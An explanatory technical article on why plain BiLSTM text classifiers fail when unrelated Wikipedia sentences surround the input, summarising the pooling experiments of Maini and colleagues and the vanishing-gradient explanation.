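# How irrelevant added text misleads text classifiers, and why recurrent models lose the middle of an input

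## Text classifiers, recurrent networks and added text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that mark a film review as positive or negative, sort a question by topic or route a customer's message to the right department. Many are neural networks, which learn the task from labeled examples.

A classifier's label should depend only on the relevant part of the text. If someone pastes two sentences about a river into a film review, the review is as favourable as it was before, so the classifier's output should not change. It often does, and how often depends on the design of the network and on where the extra sentences go. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) found that one common design did no better than guessing when unrelated Wikipedia sentences were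 added on both sides of the relevant text. Similar designs that differed in a single step between words and label remained much more accurate.

### From a review to a label

A lecture slide from Stanford (2022) uses a seven-word review: "overall I enjoyed the movie a lot". Its correct label is positive.

A recurrent classifier first replaces each word with a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. These word vectors are usually computed in advance. Maini and colleagues used GloVe vectors, which have 100 numbers per word and were computed from a corpus of six billion words. "Movie" gets the same 100 numbers in every sentence. The review becomes a sequence of seven vectors, x₁ to x₇.

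The recurrent network then processes the word vectors in order. At each word, it computes a new vector, the hidden state, from that word's vector and the previous hidden state. The hidden state at "enjoyed", h₃, therefore depends on "overall", "I" and "enjoyed", and h₇ depends on the whole review.

Reviews differ in length (the longest in the film-review data of Maini and colleagues ran to 2,470 words), but the last part of the classifier needs a vector of one fixed size. So the network has to turn its hidden states, however many there are, into one vector, s. The designs that Maini and colleagues compared differ in how they do this.

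A final layer multiplies s by a matrix of weights to get one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative, the classifier outputs "positive" with a confidence of 0.9.

Training adjusts the weights over thousands of reviews so that the correct label gets a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that the whole training signal in this setup comes from the final label. The training data doesn't mark which words matter, such as "enjoyed", and which don't, such as "the". A classifier trained this way can still work well. *Sentiment Analysis*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, builds one for IMDb film reviews that gets 85% of its test reviews right after five passes through the training data.

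### The LSTM and the BiLSTM

In the simplest recurrent network, the hidden state must both help with the current decision and carry forward whatever later steps will need. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", a network has to retain the plural "flights" after reading the singular "airline", and simple recurrent networks are bad at this because their hidden states mostly reflect the last few words.

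The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), separates the two jobs. Next to the hidden state hₜ it has a cell state cₜ for storage, and it controls the traffic in and out of the cell with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 by which the network multiplies another vector, entry by entry. Where the gate is near 1 the entry passes almost unchanged, and where it is near 0 the entry all but disappears. In the form now usual, the equations for the word at position t are:

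```
forget gate     fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
input gate      iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
output gate     oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
new material    gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

cell state      cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
hidden state    hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)
```

The matrices W and U and the vectors b contain the trained weights, which are the same at every position. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

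The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives each step. Suppose it is 0.9 at every step for some entry. A number that entered the cell at "enjoyed" then shrinks to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of its original size by the time the network reaches "lot". If seven words of other text follow the review, it shrinks to 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The input gate sets how much of the new material gₜ enters the cell. In a well-trained review classifier, we would expect it to open at "enjoyed" for the entries that record sentiment and stay nearly shut at "the". The output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state hₜ at the current word, so the cell can hold information that does not yet appear in hₜ.

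The 1997 design had no forget gate. Later researchers added one so that the network could clear its own memory. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard network with eight variants, each with one change, in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard network, and removing the forget gate or the tanh applied to the cell state before output hurt performance most.

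An LSTM that runs from left to right finishes at the last word, and its final state naturally holds more about the end of a text than about its beginning. The usual remedy is the bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM: two LSTMs with separate weights, one running from "overall" to "lot" and the other from "lot" back to "overall". A plain BiLSTM classifier keeps the state in which each of them finishes and joins the two end to end:

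```
s = ( forward state at word n ; backward state at word 1 )
```

For the seven-word review, the two LSTMs produce fourteen states, and the classifier drops twelve, keeping only the final state from each LSTM. Information from "enjoyed" can affect the label only if it survives four more steps in the forward direction or two more in the backward direction. That is easy in a review this short, but the film reviews used by Maini and colleagues averaged 240 words, so a word in the middle of a typical one is about 120 steps from either final state.

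Textbook versions vary in detail. Dive into Deep Learning joins the states of both directions at the first word and at the last, which gives four states instead of two. The two extra states add little, because each comes from an LSTM that has processed only one word, and all four are still taken from the ends of the text.

### Four ways of pooling

The alternative is pooling, which uses the hidden states at every position. Below, hₜ means the forward and backward states at word t joined into one vector, and hₜ(i) means the i-th number in that vector. Maini and colleagues compared four methods. They count attention as pooling because it also combines all the hidden states into one vector.

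```
mean-pooling     s = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

max-pooling      s(i) = the largest of h₁(i), h₂(i), …, hₙ(i)

attention        αₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ · q)
                 s  = Σₜ αₜ hₜ
                 q: a vector of weights set by training

max-attention    q(i) = the largest of h₁(i), h₂(i), …, hₙ(i)
                 ĥₜ = hₜ / ‖hₜ‖
                 αₜ = exp(ĥₜ · q) / Σⱼ exp(ĥⱼ · q)
                 s  = Σₜ αₜ hₜ
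```

Mean-pooling weights every word equally. Max-pooling takes the highest value anywhere in the text for each entry of the vector, so different entries of s can come from different words. Attention takes a weighted average, and the weight αₜ of a word grows with the match between its hidden state hₜ and a query vector q. This match is the dot product hₜ · q, which is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.

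In ordinary attention, the query q is the same for every text. After training, it amounts to a general description of an informative word for the task. Max-attention, which Maini and colleagues proposed in the same paper, computes a new query for each text by max-pooling its hidden states. It also divides each hidden state hₜ by its length ‖hₜ‖, so that only the vector's direction affects the comparison with the query. The rationale is that max-pooling already picks out a text's prominent features, and a query made of those features should give more weight to the words that carry them.

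To illustrate the differences, this example applies the formulas to invented numbers for three words of the review. The hidden states, simplified to two entries each, are (0.8, 0.1) for "enjoyed", (0.1, −0.2) for "the" and (0.3, 0.6) for "movie". The query of ordinary attention is (2, 0).

| Method | Weight on "enjoyed" | Weight on "the" | Weight on "movie" | Resulting vector s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
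| Mean-pooling | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.40, 0.17) |
| Max-pooling | supplies entry 1 | supplies nothing | supplies entry 2 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 | (0.58, 0.17) |
| Max-attention | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.43 | (0.48, 0.27) |

The query (2, 0) scores each word by its first entry alone, so attention gives "enjoyed" the most weight. Max-attention uses (0.8, 0.6) as its query and splits most of the weight between the two words that produced those values. "The" still gets a weight of 0.15 under both kinds of attention. Neither can give a word zero weight, so a long run of unimportant words can add up to a sizeable share even when each has a small weight. Under max-pooling, words that don't have the largest value in any entry contribute nothing to s, however many there are.

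### Transformers

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses no recurrence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its central operation, self-attention, computes a new vector for every position as a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions, with weights derived from the input. The network repeats this over many layers. Information can therefore pass between the first and last words of a text in one step, whereas in an LSTM it must pass through every word between them. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that self-attention needs a table of N × N weights for an input of N tokens (words or pieces of words), which becomes a problem when texts are long. Models that generate text also apply a mask, so that each token draws only on the tokens before it. To classify a text, a transformer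 such as RoBERTa commonly uses the vector at a special marker token. Maini and colleagues tried pooling the vectors of pretrained transformers instead, and accuracy on film reviews changed by only about 0.2%. They then left transformers out of the study, arguing that transformers do not favour some word positions over others as LSTMs do, but they report no experiment with added text to support this.

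### Where the added text goes

The original text is the part of an input that determines its correct label, and the added text is anything put into the input that should not change that label. In this example, the original text is the seven-word review, and the added text is two encyclopaedia-style sentences of seven words each: "The river rises in the northern hills. The town station opened in May 1871." The added text therefore makes up two thirds of the input, the same share that Maini and colleagues used when they trained classifiers on lengthened texts.

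| Placement | Input, with the original text in bold | Label in Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One-end setting, added text after | **overall I enjoyed the movie a lot** The river rises in the northern hills. The town station opened in May 1871. | left |
| One-end setting, added text before | The river rises in the northern hills. The town station opened in May 1871. **overall I enjoyed the movie a lot** | right |
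| Both-ends setting | The river rises in the northern hills. **overall I enjoyed the movie a lot** The town station opened in May 1871. | mid |
| Middle insertion | **overall I enjoyed** The river rises in the northern hills. The town station opened in May 1871. **the movie a lot** | none |

The labels "left", "mid" and "right" in the last column give the position of the original text. "Mid" means that the review is in the middle, with Wikipedia sentences on both sides, but it is easy to misread as meaning that sentences were inserted into the middle of the review. A web page that summarises the paper under the same title, *Why and when should you pool?*, captions the result more clearly as Wikipedia words "added to both ends".

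The experiment supports the claim that a plain BiLSTM easily loses text in the middle of an input when other text occupies the ends. The paper concludes in a footnote that "adversaries can easily attack middle portions of the input text", which a reader could mistake for advice to insert text in the middle.

Adding unrelated text at both ends of a review should affect a plain BiLSTM very differently from inserting it in the middle. With text at both ends, the forward LSTM finishes on "May 1871" and the backward LSTM on "The river", each after reading seven unrelated words since the review. With middle insertion, the forward LSTM finishes on "the movie a lot" and the backward LSTM on "overall I enjoyed". Both LSTMs have then just read review text when they produce the states passed to the final layer, and the unrelated sentences are far from either end. A classifier that relies on the ends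 of its input should therefore still classify the review fairly well. This is an inference from the design, since Maini and colleagues did not test middle insertion.

For anyone trying to get a message past a filter, padding both ends also has a practical advantage over inserting text in the middle, because it keeps the message in one piece for the human reader.

### What gets added, and when

The Wikipedia sentences in the 2020 experiments are random added text, because Maini and colleagues drew them without regard to the classifier or the review. A distractor is added text that someone chose because it is likely to mislead the model on a particular input. One distractor for the review above would be "The sequel was a dull, tedious failure." It contains many words associated with negative reviews, but it is about a different film, and the writer still enjoyed this one.

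Random text resembles the clutter that inputs pick up by accident, such as signatures, navigation menus and legal notices. A classifier that fails on random text has a basic weakness, because causing the failure takes no skill or knowledge of the model. Success on random text is only weak evidence that the classifier will handle sentences chosen by an adversary. Error rates measured with random text and with adversarial text are not interchangeable.

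It also matters whether the added text appears only at test time or in the training examples as well. Maini and colleagues tested both cases. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on ordinary reviews and lengthened only the test inputs, which shows whether a normally trained model ignores irrelevant sentences. A poor score there could simply mean that nothing in training resembled such inputs. In the other experiment, they added Wikipedia sentences to every training example and kept the labels unchanged, which gives the network a chance to learn that those sentences are irrelevant. A poor score here is stronger evidence of a problem with the network's design or with how training proceeds.

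The first experiment matches the situation of an outsider who can only submit text to a finished classifier. The classifier's owner can also lengthen the training examples as a precaution, as in the second experiment.

### When the correct label should stay the same

All of this assumes that the added text doesn't change the correct label. For film reviews, Maini and colleagues argue that Wikipedia sentences are statements of fact and so should not affect a review's sentiment. Their second test used Amazon product reviews, which the classifier had to sort into 20 product categories. Here the argument is that Wikipedia covers so many subjects that a random sentence is unlikely to bear on one of those few categories.

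The argument is strong for sentiment, though not conclusive, because Wikipedia also contains sentences reporting that critics loathed a film. It is somewhat weaker for product categories. The 20 categories include "Musical Instruments", "Automotive" and "Software", and Wikipedia has many sentences about guitars, cars and programs. The argument is weakest for a third dataset, used in the training experiments, which consists of answers from Yahoo! Answers sorted by topic. Nearly every encyclopaedia sentence has its own topic, so when two thirds of an input is about other things, a person asked for the topic of the whole might reasonably hesitate. The test still works for this dataset because the training labels always follow the original text, which gives the network a rule to learn even if it is not obvious from a single example.

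Unrelated text can change the correct label in some tasks. This happens when the label describes the whole input, such as its main language or whether everything in it is on topic. A new sentence can also change the correct label by commenting on the rest of the input. If the review begins with "My brother made me write the following", it is no longer evidence that anyone enjoyed the film. Such a sentence is not added text in the sense used here, and a classifier that changes its output in response has not made a mistake.

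## The BiLSTM experiment with Wikipedia sentences

Maini and colleagues ran both Wikipedia experiments on a plain BiLSTM and on a BiLSTM with each of the four pooling methods. Adding Wikipedia sentences only at test time hurt the plain BiLSTM and the versions with mean-pooling and attention. When the sentences were also added to the training examples, every pooled version recovered, given enough examples. The plain BiLSTM recovered only if the original text was at one end of the input. When long texts had Wikipedia sentences on both sides, it did no better than guessing, even after training on 20,000 examples or more.

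### Data and models

Maini and colleagues used IMDb film reviews (two labels), Yelp reviews (five levels of sentiment), Yahoo answers (ten topics) and Amazon reviews (20 categories). For the main experiments they kept only texts of more than 100 words, because they expected the plain BiLSTM to have more difficulty with longer texts. They varied the number of training examples from 1,000 to 25,000 (20,000 for IMDb) and set aside several thousand others for testing.

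Each network had a single BiLSTM layer with a hidden size of 256 and trained for 20 passes through the data. The reported results are averages over five random seeds, using the version from each run that did best on a separate validation set. The plain BiLSTM's forget gates started with a bias of 1, a standard aid that makes an untrained LSTM retain more of its cell state from word to word.

Maini and colleagues posted two versions of the paper, on 1 May and 28 October 2020. The May version uses a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, which the October version replaces with the Amazon reviews. Accuracies for the same setting often differ by about a percentage point between the two versions.

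The five classifiers performed similarly on ordinary text when trained on many examples. In the May version, with 20,000 IMDb reviews, the plain BiLSTM reached 87.6% and the pooled versions reached between 87.5% and 89.9%. The gap was wider with 1,000 reviews, where the plain BiLSTM reached 64.8% and the pooled versions between 67.5% and 73.3%.

### Wikipedia text at test time only

In the test-time experiment, Maini and colleagues measured the accuracy of classifiers trained on unaltered reviews as they raised the share of Wikipedia text in the test reviews step by step. They published the results as curves, which show the direction of change and the ranking of the methods more clearly than the exact values.

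The plain BiLSTM lost little accuracy when Wikipedia text was added at only one end, at least when that was the end it depended on less. Its accuracy fell steeply as the share of Wikipedia words grew when the same amount of text was split between both ends. Max-pooling and max-attention were the most robust wherever the text was added.

Mean-pooling and attention lost more accuracy than the two max-based methods wherever the Wikipedia text was placed, so pooling alone did not protect the classifier. Mean-pooling did worse because, in an input that is two thirds Wikipedia text, the hidden states at the review's own words make up only a third of the average, and the final layer was never trained on vectors so diluted. Attention can in principle give Wikipedia words low weights, but its query vector is learned only from reviews, and Maini and colleagues suspect that such a query adapts badly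 to test inputs containing a different kind of text.

Adding sentences also makes an input longer, which could cause errors by itself. *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* (2022) points out that LSTMs can count the items in a sequence, and that a recurrent classifier can learn to use text length as a cue when one class has longer texts than another. For example, a classifier that had learned to associate long reviews with praise might misjudge a review after added text tripled its length. But length cannot explain the gap between the placements, because at a given share of Wikipedia text the inputs are equally long whether that text is on one side of the review or both.

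### Leaning on one end

BiLSTMs trained on few examples relied more on the left end of the input than the right. In their slides on the paper, Maini and colleagues report that models trained on 1,000 or 5,000 examples hardly responded to added text as long as the original text stayed at the left end. They attribute this to a BiLSTM learning to use only one of its two LSTMs when it has few training examples. Here that would be the backward LSTM, which reads the first word last. This bias weakened as the training set grew.

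In the May version, IMDb models relied more on the left end of the input, but a Yelp model trained on 5,000 reviews relied more on the right. It coped with Wikipedia text before the review and did worse with text after it. Maini and colleagues guessed that IMDb reviewers tend to state an easily recognised verdict early and Yelp reviewers late, so a network trained on few examples would learn to rely on whichever end first proved useful. They did not test this directly. With 10,000 training examples, IMDb models still favoured the left end and Yelp models the right, so the pattern was not specific to one training-set size.

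For someone testing a classifier of this kind, a good score with text added after the input says little about text added before it.

### Wikipedia text in training as well

For the training experiment, Maini and colleagues added randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences to every training example until the added text made up about 66% of the words. They trained separate models for each placement of this text.

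At this ratio an average IMDb review of 240 words becomes an input of roughly 720 words, and in the both-ends setting about 240 words of Wikipedia separate the review from either end, if the two sides get equal amounts. These are the October version's accuracies for that setting with 10,000 training reviews:

| Classifier | Accuracy on IMDb, both-ends setting |
|---|---|
| Plain BiLSTM | 50.3% |
| Mean-pooling | 84.1% |
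| Max-pooling | 86.0% |
| Attention | 86.7% |
| Max-attention | 86.8% |

The plain BiLSTM scored 86.6% when trained on the same number of unaltered reviews, so attention and max-attention did as well on inputs that were two-thirds irrelevant text as the plain BiLSTM did on unaltered ones.

A score of 50.3% on a task with two labels is no better than chance. The IMDb test set has about 9,800 reviews, so random guessing would usually score within one percentage point of 50%. The network had learned nothing measurable about sentiment from 10,000 labeled examples, although each contained a complete review.

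The mean-pooling model also lost accuracy when Wikipedia text appeared only at test time, but it recovered most of the loss after training on such text. Its final layer can learn to work with a diluted average. The same training does not fix the plain BiLSTM when Wikipedia text is added to both ends of the input.

### Whether the test inputs were longer too

Maini and colleagues do not make entirely clear which inputs these accuracies refer to. They describe adding Wikipedia text to the training data, then write that the test set "remains the same" so that results for different training-set sizes are comparable. The test set could be one fixed set of lengthened reviews or the original, unaltered reviews.

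The models trained on lengthened reviews were probably tested on lengthened reviews too. The paper also measures word importance in these models, using a test set whose inputs have Wikipedia text in the same positions as in training. The instructions for the released code, in *Analyzing Pooling in Recurrent Architectures* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020), don't settle the question. They give one command that trains a model with the Wikipedia option set to "mid", and a separate command, with the option set to "none", that changes the test inputs of a normally trained model. They list no step for testing a model trained on lengthened reviews against ordinary ones, which is consistent with the option applying to both training and testing but doesn't prove it.

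Whether the test reviews were also altered matters more for interpreting the pooled classifiers' scores than the plain BiLSTM's. If they were unaltered, the pooled classifiers' high scores would show only that training on text that is two-thirds irrelevant does little harm, not that these models can ignore such text in a new input. The plain BiLSTM's score would be at least as bad a result, because the model would have failed to classify ordinary reviews with no irrelevant text added.

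### More training examples

More data is the usual remedy for a poor classifier, and for the plain BiLSTM it worked in one setting and failed in the other. The May version gives the fullest series for IMDb, with Wikipedia text in the training examples in all columns but the first:

| Training reviews | Unaltered reviews | Original text at left end | Original text at right end | Both-ends setting |
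|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.8% | 65.7% | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| 2,000 | 74.5% | 73.3% | 57.6% | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | 82.8% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 50.3% |
| 10,000 | 85.8% | 83.6% | 85.5% | 50.3% |
| 20,000 | 87.6% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 50.8% |

With the review at the right end, the network started at chance and then caught up completely. The October version has the same pattern, with 53.5% at 1,000 examples and 85.9% at 10,000. So a network that scores at chance with 1,000 examples may still be able to learn the task. In the both-ends setting, though, twenty times as much data changed the average by less than one point.

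The difference between the left and right columns at 1,000 examples is harder to explain. The left end also did better on Yahoo (45.1% against 19.3%) and Yelp (39.0% against 31.8%). A guess about where reviewers put their verdicts doesn't explain this, since the whole review is at one end here and Yelp models had relied more on the right end in the test-time experiment. One possible cause, which Maini and colleagues do not discuss, is the way shorter texts are padded. Networks process texts in batches of equal length, and the researchers mention in a footnote that shorter sequences in a batch might be filled with zeros on the right. If the forward LSTM had to run through those zeros after the last word, text at the right end would be at a disadvantage.

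### Yahoo, Yelp and Amazon

On tasks with more than two labels, the right comparison is a classifier that always gives the most common label. Maini and colleagues found that the plain BiLSTM in the both-ends setting fell to about that level on Yahoo and Yelp too, at roughly 12% and 32%. The Yahoo figures in the May version also show how much the pooled classifiers depended on the amount of data:

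| Classifier | Unaltered, 1,000 examples | Both-ends, 1,000 examples | Unaltered, 25,000 examples | Both-ends, 25,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BiLSTM | 42.9% | 12.1% | 67.4% | 14.3% |
| Mean-pooling | 46.1% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Max-pooling | 50.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Attention | 41.9% | 28.4% | 67.7% | 64.8% |
| Max-attention | 51.4% | 39.4% | 68.1% | 66.2% |

With 25,000 examples, pooling almost eliminated the accuracy loss from the Wikipedia text. With 1,000, each pooled classifier lost at least 12 points. Attention's accuracy fell from 41.9% to 28.4%, and on Yelp from 42.8% to 33.6%, barely above the score for always choosing the most common label. It also fell on Amazon. Maini and colleagues attribute attention's losses to the query vector, which needs a lot of data before it can separate informative words from the rest. In the May version, their own max-attention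 did best in the both-ends setting on all three datasets with 1,000 examples.

The plain BiLSTM was not always the worst choice. On Yahoo, with 1,000 examples and the original text at the left end, it scored 45.1%, the best of the five, compared with 39.8% for max-attention and 26.5% for ordinary attention. Relying mainly on the first words helps when the important text always comes first and examples are scarce, but a network that does this also stands to lose the most accuracy when the text moves.

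On Yahoo, the plain BiLSTM averaged 14.3% over five runs with 25,000 examples. The spread between runs was 3.2 points, up from 0.9 with 10,000 examples, so one or more runs may have begun to learn from the middle. The failure could therefore be due to extremely slow learning. The experiment doesn't show how many more examples the model would need to recover fully.

In the October version, the BiLSTM trained on 25,000 long Amazon reviews scored 7.8% in the both-ends setting, again about what it would get by always guessing the same class.

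### Overfitting as an explanation

A network with many trainable values can memorise a small training set without learning anything general from it. Maini and colleagues tested whether this alone explained the poor results by repeating the experiments with the word vectors fixed, which cut the number of trainable values to a quarter. The plain BiLSTM's accuracy on IMDb in the both-ends setting remained between 49.7% and 50.6% at every training-set size.

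They also tried two standard ways of discouraging memorisation on IMDb: DropConnect, which randomly switches off connections during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. They tried each at several strengths, and accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points across the classifiers. The plain BiLSTM still had the same trouble, even after as many as 50 passes through the data. These checks make it unlikely that slightly more careful training would have fixed this, but they are far from a full search of the possible designs and settings.

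### Shorter texts

Distance to the nearest end of the input matters a great deal. Maini and colleagues repeated the training experiment on Yahoo, Yelp and Amazon texts of under 100 words (IMDb had too few). The short Yahoo answers average 30 words, so at the same ratio they have only about 30 Wikipedia words on each side, compared with around 200 for the long answers.

With 25,000 examples, the plain BiLSTM did learn from the middle of the input. With Wikipedia sentences added at both ends, it scored 36.2% on Yahoo, against 45.9% on unaltered short answers, and 60.4% on Yelp, against 68.9%. The improvement was largest on Amazon, where the October version gives 51.5% for short reviews in place of 7.8% for long ones.

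The recovery was incomplete. The pooled classifiers scored between 38.6% and 41.6% on the short Yahoo answers and between 67.4% and 68.9% on the short Yelp reviews. On short Amazon reviews, the plain BiLSTM reached 58.4% when the original text was at the right end, so Wikipedia text on both sides still lowered the score by about 7 points.

Good results on short texts also depended on having enough training data. When trained on 1,000 short Yahoo answers, the plain BiLSTM got 10.6% in the both-ends setting, less than half its score on unaltered answers, while max-attention got 20.0%. On Yelp with 1,000 examples, all five classifiers scored between 51.4% and 52.8%, and the plain BiLSTM got the same score in every run, which suggests that it gave every review the most common label. Maini and colleagues write that the learning problems are "largely absent" in short texts, which is a good description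 of the results with 25,000 examples but not of those with 1,000.

### A simpler clue in the middle

The May version includes a task with a much more obvious clue. The classifier had to identify the gender of the person described in a Wikipedia paragraph. Without adding any text, Maini and colleagues kept gendered pronouns like "he" and "she" in only one part of the paragraph, either the left end, the middle or the right end, and replaced the rest with neutral ones.

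With the pronouns left in the middle, the plain BiLSTM scored 76.7% after 1,000 examples and 99.5% after 5,000, while max-pooling scored 99.8% after 1,000. A plain BiLSTM seems able to learn from the middle when the clue is a single common word and the text is fairly short (these paragraphs average 143 words). The evidence is weaker than the high scores make it look, because first names may have remained in the paragraphs, and a biography usually gives its subject's name at the start. The comparison between classifiers is more informative because, with few examples, max-pooling found the clue far more reliably than mean-pooling (80.6%) or attention (78.8%).

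### Limits of the experiments and later work

All of these networks are small. They have one layer and the same hidden size, and were trained on at most 25,000 examples. Maini and colleagues did not search for a plain BiLSTM architecture that could handle the both-ends setting. A deeper or wider network, or one trained on millions of texts, might learn from the middle. The 50.3% on IMDb comes from one fairly ordinary setup and does not establish a limit for all recurrent classifiers.

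The training experiment also used a single proportion of added text and a fixed placement for each model. Someone who wanted a robust classifier would probably vary both, placing the original text at the start, middle or end. A plain BiLSTM might then learn about sentiment from the easy placements and apply some of what it learned to the hard one. Maini and colleagues do not report training on such a mixture.

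Max-pooling and max-attention did well, but all the added text was random, so the experiment did not test how they handle distractors. With max-pooling, a distractor full of strong sentiment words could in principle supply many of the largest values and displace those from the review.

No one seems to have independently replicated the Wikipedia experiments. *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* concerns a different weakness of recurrent classifiers. The closest thing to a second measurement comes from the same four researchers, who revised their paper between May and October 2020. In the both-ends setting on IMDb with 10,000 examples, attention scored 83.2% in May and 86.7% in October, which moved it from last to second among the pooling methods. Max-attention went from 87.2% to 86.8%, and the plain BiLSTM scored 50.3% both times. The ranking of the pooling methods is therefore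 much less certain than each method's lead of more than 30 points over the plain BiLSTM.

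## Why the BiLSTM loses the middle, and what pooling changes

In a plain BiLSTM, a word in the middle of a long input affects the label only through a long chain of hidden states. During training, the gradient for that word travels back along the same chain and usually shrinks on the way. In the plain BiLSTMs that Maini and colleagues trained, it shrank so much that the networks could fit their training reviews using the words at the ends before they learned to use the middle.

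### How the training signal shrinks

Training lowers the loss, L, which for these classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Backpropagation works backward from the loss and computes a gradient for every quantity in the network. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that quantity changed slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient at a hidden state, ∂L/∂hₜ, is close to zero, training gets almost no information about how the network should have processed word t.

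In an LSTM, the main route back is the cell state. Because the forget gate scales each entry of it at every step, a small change to an entry of cₜ₋₁ changes the same entry of cₜ by fₜ times as much, and over many steps these factors multiply:

```
∂cₙ/∂cₜ ≈ fₜ₊₁ ⊙ fₜ₊₂ ⊙ … ⊙ fₙ
```

At the start of training, the forget gate is roughly σ(b_f), because the other terms inside it are still small. With a starting bias of 1, as in the plain BiLSTM of Maini and colleagues, the gate is about 0.73. After 44 steps, about a millionth of the signal is left (0.73⁴⁴).

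In the both-ends setting, even the outermost words of an average IMDb review are about 240 steps from the nearest end of the input. The table shows how much of the signal remains over that distance and over the 50 steps from the middle of a 100-word text to its end.

| Forget bias | Gate | Left after 50 steps | Left after 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻³³ |
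| 2 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Maini and colleagues cite earlier advice to start the bias between 1 and 2, but neither value preserves a useful amount of the signal over 240 steps. The gates have to get very close to 1. At 0.99, 9% of the signal arrives, compared with 79% at 0.999.

This creates a circular problem. Training raises the forget gate only if remembering the middle would lower the loss, but the gradient reflects that benefit only to the extent that information from the middle already reaches the end.

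The same product also determines how much of a stored word survives the forward pass. This matters for the test-time experiment, because vanishing gradients cannot directly explain errors on inputs that were not used in training. A likelier cause of those errors is that the stored review fades, or that information from the Wikipedia words overwrites it.

This estimate, the product of forget gates, gives a sense of scale but does not predict what a particular network will do. Real gates differ from entry to entry and from word to word, and they change during training. A few entries with gates near 1 can carry a signal that the average gate would lose. The hidden state also feeds into the gates and the new material at the next word, which gives the gradient other routes that can add to the signal, cancel part of it, or even make it grow. In their slides, Maini and colleagues mention earlier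 work in which LSTM gradients at the first word exploded on classification tasks, and a claim from other work that vanishing gets worse as training goes on.

### Gradients in the trained networks

Maini and colleagues measured the length of the gradient vector at every word after training on the first 500 IMDb reviews. To compare reviews of different lengths, they stretched or compressed each one to 100 positions and averaged the values. In the plain BiLSTM, the gradient fell to around 10⁻⁶ toward the middle. They also tested a BiLSTM with a standard initialisation, without the raised forget bias. Their paper reports that its gradient in the middle was about 10⁻¹⁵ times the gradient at the ends, but their slides and web page give 10⁻¹⁰. With all four pooling methods, the gradient was almost the same at every position.

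These values are close to the table's values for 50 steps, although the middle of an average review is 120 steps from either end. This is probably because the signal shrinks exponentially with distance, so the shortest reviews dominate the average. Those reviews have just over 100 words, which puts their middle about 50 steps from either end.

To follow the problem over the course of training, the paper defines the vanishing ratio:

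```
vanishing ratio = ‖∂L/∂h_mid‖ / ‖∂L/∂h_end‖
```

A ratio of 1 means the middle word gets as much gradient as the end word, and a ratio near 0 means training learns almost nothing from the middle. Maini and colleagues used the left end as the "end" because shorter texts in a batch may be padded with zeros on the right. A caption in the paper's appendix inverts the fraction, and the web page gives the correct fraction but wrongly describes higher values as worse vanishing.

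The ratio is most informative when the network has nearly finished fitting its training data, because little learning happens after that. Maini and colleagues recorded it when each classifier reached 95% accuracy on its training examples. With 1,000 reviews, the plain BiLSTM's ratio was 0.005, so the middle word got one two-hundredth as much gradient as the end. Max-attention's ratio was 0.69. Ordinary attention's was 3.87, so the middle got nearly four times as much gradient as the end. With 20,000 reviews, the pooled classifiers all had ratios between 0.53 and 1.32.

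### Fitting the training set from the ends

The plain BiLSTM's ratio rises as training continues, so its gates slowly learn to carry information from further away. Maini and colleagues argue that this happens too late. With 1,000 reviews, the ratio was still about 0.001 after 200 batches of 64, or roughly 13 passes through the data. By then the network classified nearly all its training reviews correctly, using their first and last few words.

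Once a network fits its training set, the gradient fades everywhere. For a classifier with a softmax output, the gradient at the score of the correct label is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that label. At p = 0.5 its size is 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is only 0.01. Every gradient further back contains this factor. According to the slides, by the time the measured ratios settle, the loss is so low that the weights hardly change.

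This explanation fits the both-ends result, although the ratios come from ordinary reviews. When Wikipedia sentences fill both ends, the words with the strongest gradients have nothing to do with sentiment. Since no two inputs have the same Wikipedia sentences, a network can still lower its training loss by memorising which sentences came with which label, but this doesn't help it classify new reviews.

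It may also explain why 20,000 examples were enough for ordinary reviews but useless in the both-ends setting. In an ordinary review, informative words occur throughout. Learning to use the fifth word from the end can raise the network's forget gates a little, which brings the tenth word within reach, and so on inward. In the both-ends setting, the first 240 words from either end provide no signal to start this process. Maini and colleagues do not make this argument, but it would also explain the much better results on short texts, where the Wikipedia passages are short too.

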